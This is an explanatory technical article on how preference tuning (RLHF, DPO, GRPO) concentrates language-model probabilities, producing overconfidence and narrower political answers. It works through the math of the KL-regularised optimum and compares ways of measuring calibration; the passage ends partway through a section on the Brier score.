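# How preference tuning affects calibration and the diversity of political opinions in GPT-4-class language models

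## How GPT-4-class models are trained, and the two findings in question

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of language models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, then adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. This does much to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Two results from 2023 suggested that it also has drawbacks. One concerned calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and the other concerned the range of political opinion in a model's answers. Both are claims about the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which begin to form in earlier training, well before people judge any responses.

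### The base model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next receive more probability. A model with only this training is called a base model.

OpenAI described GPT-4's training data as a web-scale collection that includes correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies. A base model predicts such text best by matching its frequencies. If 60% of similar passages continue one way and 40% another, the best prediction gives the two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, even if one of them is false or unpleasant.

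This makes a base model awkward to use. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of its safety testing, analyses two tuned versions of GPT-4 but not the base model, because outside experts could not use the base model effectively to bring out the behaviours they were looking for.

### Token probabilities, entropy and temperature

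Multiple-choice questions make a model's probabilities easy to measure. A researcher writes out the question with its options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads off the probability of each option letter as the next token, without having the model generate any text. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100%, are the model's answer distribution for that question.

Suppose the distribution is 60% for A, 20% for B and 10% each for C and D. Its entropy measures how spread out it is:

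$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With four options, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. The entropy in the example is 1.57 bits.

Temperature is a setting that makes a distribution sharper or flatter without retraining the model. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The same example at three temperatures looks like this:

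| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0.77 bits |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.57 bits |
| 2 | 42% | 24% | 17% | 17% | 1.89 bits |

Temperature changes how confident the model looks and how varied its sampled answers are, but never the ranking of the options, so A remains the most likely answer at every temperature. Training can also sharpen a distribution, by changing the model's parameters. Unlike temperature, it can reorder the options, and its effect can differ from question to question.

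### From base model to tuned model

The fullest public account of OpenAI's training method predates GPT-4. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts, most of which were customer requests to OpenAI or tasks the contractors had made up. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. This step uses the same kind of objective as GPT-3's original training, but on a much smaller and more uniform body of text.

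Next came the reward model, which gives a response a score meant to predict human preference. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, and every ranking yields a set of pairwise comparisons (six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine). The researchers fitted the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts the choice between the two responses:

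$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Under this model, a labeller is equally likely to choose either response if their scores are equal, and will choose a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

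In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage and needed no new human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of the contractors. The whole procedure, from human comparisons through the reward model to this optimisation, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

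Left to maximise the score alone, a model tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore includes a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol π stands for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. In practice, the trainer takes the probability π gives a response, divides it by the probability π_ref gives it, and subtracts β times the natural logarithm of that ratio from the response's score. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was before reinforcement learning loses about 2.3β points.

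Ouyang and colleagues said they added the KL penalty to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty also preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. So the people who designed these methods expected some narrowing and included a penalty to limit it. But the penalty only keeps the model close to its supervised fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning had already reduced calibration or variety, the penalty would not restore it.

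Developers accept these complications because people prefer the resulting models' answers. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in about 85% of direct comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the model was trained with RLHF but omits the details of the data and the training method. It does say that during RLHF, classifiers built from GPT-4 itself checked responses against a written rubric and supplied extra reward, for instance for refusing a dangerous request in the desired style. Because the tuned GPT-4 went through several kinds of training, comparing it with the base model cannot separate their effects.

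### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a training loop in which the language model keeps generating text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop both. Their starting point is a known result: the RLHF objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal tuned model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which would take far too much computation, so the formula is of little direct use.

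The trick is to read the equation backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. This leaves a formula for human preferences written only in terms of the probabilities of two language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this formula to the comparison data. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

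DPO takes less compute and is more stable than PPO, although the original experiments only tested models with up to 6 billion parameters. In theory, it has the same optimum as RLHF when both use the same β and reference model. If the RLHF objective concentrates probability on a few answers, we should not expect switching to DPO to prevent this.

### The two findings and the passage that joined them

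OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. It found that the probabilities the base model gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were correct. After post-training, the probabilities matched significantly less closely.

The other finding, about opinions, comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The study put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and compared their answer distributions with those of American respondents. One tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, even on subjects that divide people.

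A few months later, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) discussed the two findings together in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their survey covers the weaknesses of the method, which Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat also used by then. One weakness is mode collapse, the tendency of a model's outputs to concentrate on a few of the possibilities. They cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning makes samples less diverse, then present GPT-4's loss of calibration and the narrow range of political answers as further signs of mode collapse.

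They suggest that a change in training objective is a plausible partial cause. Prediction training rewards a model for giving each continuation the probability it has in the data, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for producing high-scoring responses with high probability. They classify the problem as one that better methods could address within RLHF, and note that users would sometimes want this narrowing.

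The survey links the two findings in a short passage that reports no new experiment. Neither of the original works measured both effects in the same model. The link is a reasonable hypothesis, and it has some support because both findings rest on the same quantity, the probability of an option letter as the next token.

Elsewhere in the survey, Casper and colleagues cite the opinion study for the separate claim that OpenAI's models became more politically biased after RLHF. They suspect the selection of human evaluators but call the exact cause unclear. Bias here means how closely the answers resemble one group's views, which is different from how varied the answers are. A model that always put 99% of its probability on the conservative option would be as narrow as one that always chose the liberal option, and a model with widely spread answers could still lean to one side.

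### Which models the findings cover

Only the calibration result is about GPT-4, although people often quote both findings as facts about it. Santurkar and colleagues measured political opinions in other models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

The models "tuned on human feedback" in their study were not all trained the same way. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, according to *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, an article by Scale, a company that supplies training data. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had only supervised fine-tuning, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated highly. The model trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-003, gave the near-certain answers, which fits Casper and colleagues' account.

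The large OpenAI base model in the study, davinci, belongs to the GPT-3 series, while text-davinci-003 belongs to the later GPT-3.5 series, so some of the difference between them may come from changes other than preference tuning. The GPT-4 comparison does not have this problem, since OpenAI tested the same model before and after post-training, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's result largely on trust.

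Repeating both tests on the base and tuned versions of many commercial models would help, but this is mostly impossible because companies release only the tuned version. OpenAI has made some exceptions for researchers. *Researcher Access Grant*, a user's post on its developer forum, lists "GPT-4 Base Access" among the options on an application form. OpenAI has not made such access general. Its July 2026 offer of free ChatGPT use to 100,000 academics did not include the model weights (the trained parameters) that AI researchers had asked for, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic say that withholding the weights helps prevent misuse.

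*Structured Access for Third Party Research* found, from interviews and a literature review, that access also shapes what researchers choose to study. Researchers studying the effects of tuning have accordingly moved to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, often for both the base and tuned versions. This lets anyone ask the same questions before and after tuning, or tune a model themselves and change one part of the process at a time. But the training methods differ from OpenAI's, and many of the models are much smaller than commercial ones, so applying the results to GPT-4 means assuming they hold there too, which few people outside OpenAI can check.

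## Why training on a reward concentrates probability on few answers

RLHF can turn a mild human preference into near-certainty even when the reward model is accurate and the training works perfectly. This follows from the formula for the ideal tuned model, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. Putting small numbers into the formula produces both overconfidence on exam questions and a narrow range of answers to political ones. The size of the effect depends heavily on β, the weight of the KL penalty.

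### The optimum of the RLHF objective

The ideal tuned model, π*, gives each answer its starting probability times e to the power r(y)/β, divided by Z. To check that this really is the maximum, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the RLHF objective, written here as J(π) for a single prompt. The starting probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

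Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π equals π*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that maximising the objective therefore moves the model towards a fixed target. If that target is narrow, better training only brings the model closer to it.

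The formula is easier to use as a ratio, because Z drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{\,(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by a factor that depends on the reward gap divided by β. Halving β squares that factor. Doubling both β and all the rewards changes nothing, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

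### What happens to a 60–40 preference

Suppose raters compare two short answers, A and B, and 60% of them prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that predicts this split is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. Tuning then multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5 to the power 1/β.

If the base model gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the tuned model gives A 60%, exactly the raters' share. If β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the tuned model gives A 98%. The raters are no more united than before. (In practice the starting point is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. These examples skip that stage and start from the base model.)

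| β | Factor on the odds of A | A after tuning, if 50% before | A after tuning, if 70% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The right-hand column can represent a set of factual questions. The base model assigns its most likely answer, A, a probability of 70% on each question, and A is correct on 70% of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose raters find A more convincing 60% of the time, whether or not it is correct. After tuning with β at 0.1, the model assigns A a probability of about 99% on every question, but A is still correct on only 70% of them.

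If the raters instead leaned 60–40 towards the correct answer on each question, and the model could learn from the reward which answer that was, it would assign the correct answer a probability of at least 96% on every question. High confidence would then be justified. So the overconfidence comes from whatever raises an answer's reward without making it more likely to be true. On new questions, the model has no raters to consult and can rely only on its own knowledge.

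Suppose the public splits 60 to 40 between positions A and B on a political question, and raters are typical of the public and choose the position they agree with. If the model starts with equal probability on A and B, and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives A 98% and B, the view of 40% of people, less than 2%. The arithmetic is the same here, although calibration in the usual sense does not apply because there is no correct answer. The result resembles the near-certain answers that Santurkar and colleagues found in text-davinci-003. However, real raters judge whole responses and may prefer one that is balanced or declines to take sides, so it is hard to know what reward gap training would produce between two bare option letters.

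Tuning can also change which answer is more likely. Suppose the base model had given A only 30%, because most text on the subject favours B. With β at 0.1, the tuned model gives A 96%. GX-Chen and colleagues give the condition for two answers to be equally likely after tuning, which this example meets when β is about 0.48. With a larger β, B remains more likely. The raters, the base model and β together determine which answer is more likely, but a small β concentrates probability on that answer whichever it is.

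### Cross-entropy and proper losses

Base models learn from a different objective, cross-entropy, which charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take the factual questions again, and suppose the model cannot tell the ones where A is correct from the ones where it is not. It has to give A the same probability p on all of them. Its average cross-entropy is

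$$-0.7 \ln p \;-\; 0.3 \ln (1-p)$$

which is smallest when p is 0.7. Now suppose we instead sample an answer from the model and pay it 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The average payment is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is largest when p is 1. An honest 70% earns 0.58 on average and certainty earns 0.70. An exam candidate who is 70% sure of A is in the same position, and should write A every time.

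Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises it on average. Cross-entropy is proper, but a reward for correct answers is not a proper way to score probabilities. The average reward is linear in the probability the model gives an answer, so maximising it pushes that probability towards 0 or 1.

That alone does not explain why base models are calibrated. Training never reaches the lowest possible loss, and cross-entropy applies to tokens, while people care about the calibration of answers, which a model can phrase in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) try to explain this calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and define the model's confidence as the total probability of its most likely group.

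They then consider a simple re-weighting. For each level of confidence, they choose a number τ between −1 and 1, multiply the probability of every response in the top group by e to the power τ, and rescale. Questions on which the model is equally confident therefore get the same τ. Their central theorem is that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no re-weighting of this kind lowers its cross-entropy.

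Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% on a set of two-answer questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the top answer's probability by about 0.64, then rescaling both probabilities to sum to 1, lowers its confidence to 60% and the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. A similar adjustment can lower the loss of any miscalibrated model, so if no such adjustment helps, the model's confidence must already match its accuracy.

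The optimal RLHF policy also re-weights the base model's probabilities by an exponential factor, but the reward, not the cross-entropy, determines the size of the re-weighting. In the factual example above, the base model is calibrated, so re-weighting its confidence cannot lower the cross-entropy loss. With β at 0.1, the RLHF re-weighting raises that loss from 0.61 to 1.48.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the equivalence and extend it to approximately calibrated models and to any proper loss. Their argument from this theorem to the claim that real base models will be calibrated has weaker support.

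- They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. They call this plausible and cite an earlier theorem that supports it in part, but they do not prove it for language models.
- They also need confidence re-weightings to be easy to learn for a model that writes one token at a time. Here they prove something related. If the model can already work out, at each point in a response, how likely it is to end up in its top group, then a small addition to the network is enough to carry out the re-weighting. That shows the network could represent the change, which is weaker than showing that training would find it.

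Together, these give what the researchers call a heuristic claim, that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. This should hold for short factual answers but can fail when the model reasons at length first, since it may not be able to predict which answer the reasoning will lead to. Their experiments mostly support this. The questions also have to resemble the training data, so the researchers would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where the common answer in human text is often false.

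Supervised fine-tuning also uses cross-entropy, so the same reasoning applies to it. That reasoning gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for cases where a tuned model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. Their simplest example has no KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one response, that response gets a slightly higher reward, and the model maximises its average reward by giving it every time.

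Adding the penalty does not fully solve this. A tuned model's probabilities match the raters' preferences when β is 1 and the starting model gives the responses equal probability, as in the top row of the table above. But no real language model does this for all sensible responses. Tuning multiplies the starting model's probabilities by the raters' preferences, which distorts the result even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Replacing the penalty's KL divergence with another from the same mathematical family does not remove the distortion. Stopping training early reduces it, but the training target is still distorted.

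Their experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B suggest this matters in practice. When they sampled two responses to a prompt, the starting model often gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one of them, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length explains some of this imbalance. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one. If so, that part of the imbalance should not affect multiple-choice questions, where every answer is a single letter.

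The penalty is hard to set well because it does two jobs. It splits into

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where H is the entropy of the tuned model's answers. One term favours variety and the other favours responses that the starting model found likely. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from its starting point also weakens the incentive for variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces collapse to this coupling. It includes a proof that, when groups of people disagree, standard RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude, which reduces diversity and worsens the calibration of token probabilities.

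*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the weak sense that every answer the starting model could give remains possible. This is because the RLHF optimum multiplies each starting probability by an exponential, which is never zero. The result is compatible with probability concentrating on few answers, since a possible answer can still be so unlikely that nobody would ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of just 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

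When two answers have exactly the same reward, as two correct solutions to a maths problem often do, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution was 15 times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. Similarly, if a reward model scored both sides of a political question equally, training would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Training narrows the distribution only when rewards differ, though a tiny difference is enough when β is small.

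DPO has the same target in theory, but the form of its data can concentrate probability further. A typical dataset contains each pair of responses once, with one verdict. Taken by itself, such a pair records a unanimous preference, and an infinite reward gap fits that best. At any value of β, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. Disagreement between similar examples, or the end of training, limits this drift.

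Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe preference collapse under both methods as an inequality:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)} > P(y_w \succ y_l)$$

The left side is the tuned model's relative probability for the preferred response y_w over the rejected one y_l, and the right side is the share of people who prefer y_w. They argue that this pattern carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The explanation of GPT-4's miscalibration depends on this claim because people mostly compare conversational responses, not answers to exam questions. The formula for the optimum cannot establish the claim, since it gives the ideal probabilities only for prompts that training covers. Experiments are needed to show how a network behaves on other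 kinds of prompt.

### Whether reward training has to cause overconfidence

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the stronger claim that reward optimisation inherently produces overconfidence. They cover PPO, DPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. In PPO and GRPO, the size of an update depends on a response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. They argue that a response with even a slight advantage gains probability at every update until the model assigns it a probability near 1. DPO trains only the relative probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, so nothing in it ties the absolute probabilities to the frequencies in the data either.

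This analysis leaves out the KL penalty and is correct for training without one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the penalty only opposes it. With a penalty, however, an answer stops gaining probability once the model reaches the optimum, and the distance to that optimum depends on the reward gap divided by β. In the table above, a calibrated probability of 70% rises only to 78% when β is 1, and it would not rise at all if there were no reward gap.

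In Xie and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty was far too weak to make a difference. Their GRPO runs used a β of 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model can tell only that answer A has a 70% chance of being correct and B a 30% chance. A then earns 0.4 more than B on average, so the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by e^400. Keeping the tuned model's confidence in A at or below 75% would require a β of about 1.6, roughly 1,600 times the value they used.

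A penalty that strong reduces accuracy. Sampled answers from the 75% model would be correct 60% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that always chose A. A developer who wants correct answers therefore has a good reason to keep the penalty weak, which tends to produce overconfidence. Common settings thus tend to make models overconfident, although the objective does not make this unavoidable.

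Their measurements support this account less than the theory does. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so they had no untouched base model for comparison. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.163 to 0.135 after GRPO and to 0.117 after DPO. The researchers attribute this to higher accuracy, which rose from 78% to about 81% under both methods. That is plausible because the model's confidence could hardly rise further. When they sorted answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, into tenths by confidence, average confidence was above 99% even in the second-lowest tenth, both before and after GRPO, but only just over half of those answers were correct. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data cut the calibration error to 0.034, which is better evidence for their account.

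GRPO also made the model too sure that some of its answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes". After GRPO, one tenth of the answers had an average confidence of about 1%, yet 44% of them were correct. The probabilities moved towards both 0 and 1, so "sharpening" describes the change better than "overconfidence".

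### Raters' taste for familiar text

The examples so far assumed that raters prefer one answer for what it says. They may also prefer it because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and connect it to findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. They model the reward as

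$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where r_true is the real merit of the response and α is the strength of the bias. The probability under a base model serves as the measure of how typical a text is. (The full equation also has a noise term, which cancels.) Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

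When raters see no difference in merit between several answers, the second factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the starting distribution raised to a power greater than one. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature. When α equals β, the power is 2 and the temperature is 0.5, so if there are only two such answers, one that starts at 70% probability rises to 84%.

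*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

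They also ran a broader check with five base models and four preference datasets. The base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the judgements for one of those datasets, so the preference for more probable responses may not be limited to people.

I would be cautious about using these numbers to estimate the amount of sharpening. Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised response may be both more helpful and more probable, and the estimate of α would count some of the preference for it as bias. The researchers also fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so we cannot simply combine 0.57 with a developer's β. The existence of the bias looks well supported, but its share of the sharpening in any commercial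 model is unknown.

Typicality bias and ordinary preferences should affect the distribution differently. If typicality bias were the only cause of the concentration, sampling at one higher temperature would restore the original distribution exactly, but no single temperature can undo the effect of preferences for particular answers.

Training on a reward does not guarantee that a given model will be too narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the humans they are meant to match. It also cites work in which the largest loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning for some model families and during DPO for others. Training with cross-entropy can narrow a model too, because it fits the model to whatever data the developer supplies. If the example answers all take a similar position,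 a model that matches their frequencies perfectly will also take that position.

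## How calibration is measured

Measuring calibration requires knowing how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was correct. Most benchmarks already supply both, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Yet they found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, but later releases did not follow its example. Much of the later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who choose their own measures, and the choice of measure alone can halve the reported error.

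### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

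Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here B is the number of bins, N is the total number of answers, and n_b is the number of answers in bin b. That bin's accuracy and average confidence are acc(b) and conf(b). ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of answers.

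A model that answers four-option questions might always give its top option a probability of 0.91 and each of the other three 0.03. If its top option is right 70% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.21, because all its top answers fall into one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.91 − 0.70.

A model can have a low ECE without knowing much. Xiao and colleagues note that a model that assigns 25% to every option on every question has an ECE of zero if the correct answers are evenly distributed over the letters.

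### How the bins change the result

Language models tend to be confident, so most of their answers fall in the top one or two bins when the bins have equal width. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that errors within a bin can then cancel. Suppose half the answers in the top bin have a confidence of 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. The bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence differs from accuracy by eight points in each half.

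Narrower bins reduce this cancellation. Splitting a bin in two can never lower the ECE and often raises it. But narrow bins hold fewer answers, which makes their accuracy noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model has 25 answers in a bin at 70% confidence, the bin's accuracy will differ from 70% by about seven points on average, by chance alone. ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, so this noise doesn't average out across bins, and a well-calibrated model can get a mediocre ECE on a small test.

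Another option is to give every bin the same number of answers. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, earlier work found that this makes the estimate less biased. The choice of bins can also change the ECE a good deal. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, the exam-style test that OpenAI used for GPT-4. For the same set of answers and ratings from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, the ECE was 0.115 with ten equal-width bins, 0.078 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, and 0.145 with twenty equal-width bins.

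No simple correction converts one kind of figure into the other. Equal-width bins gave the higher error here, but *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) cites earlier evidence that they typically give the lower one. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid hard bin edges by using SmoothECE, which averages over nearby confidence levels. These choices can affect a study's conclusions. In tests on image classifiers, Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of methods for repairing calibration changed drastically with the measure.

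### Scoring the top answer or every option

The ECE of 0.21 above covers only the model's top answers. A researcher can instead treat each of the four probabilities as a separate prediction that this option is correct. The model then makes four predictions per question:

| Probability given | Share of predictions | How often the option is correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 25% | 70% | 0.21 |
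| 0.03 | 75% | 10% | 0.07 |

The 10% comes from the questions the model gets wrong. On those 30%, the correct answer is one of the three options it thought unlikely, so each of these is correct 10% of the time on average. The ECE over all options is

$$0.25 \times 0.21 + 0.75 \times 0.07 = 0.105$$

which is exactly half the top-answer figure, for the same model and the same answers. On a reliability diagram, the model would now have one point below the diagonal on the right and another above it on the left. Both come from the same fault, since the probability that the top option has in excess is missing from the others.

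For a model like this one, the all-option ECE on a test with k options is 2/k times the top-answer ECE, so with ten options a top-answer ECE of 0.21 would correspond to an all-option ECE of 0.042. The all-option ECE also depends on the bins. Ten bins with equal numbers of probabilities would group some of the 0.91s with some of the 0.03s, so their errors would partly cancel and the four-option figure would fall from 0.105 to 0.098.

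OpenAI's calibration plot for GPT-4 groups predictions by the probability the model gave to each of the four options, A, B, C and D. Another early plot, in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), uses only the probability of the selected answer, so the two plots would differ even if they covered the same questions.

The variant can change within one paper. In the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew their calibration charts from every option but computed ECE from top answers only, to match other work, which they note makes the ECE larger. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) also scored top answers in ten equal-size bins. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der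 Wense (2026) describe a third combination, with all four options in ten equal-width bins. An ECE of 0.10 could mean quite different things in these three papers.

Xiao and colleagues report confidence-ECE for the top answer and classwise-ECE for every option. Classwise-ECE computes the error separately for A, B, C and D before averaging, which can reveal a bias towards one letter that pooling would hide. Papers use these names inconsistently. Some say "top-label ECE" for what others call confidence-ECE, and *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* uses "top-label" for something else. Comparing two figures is safer after checking the formula and binning rule behind each.

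### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

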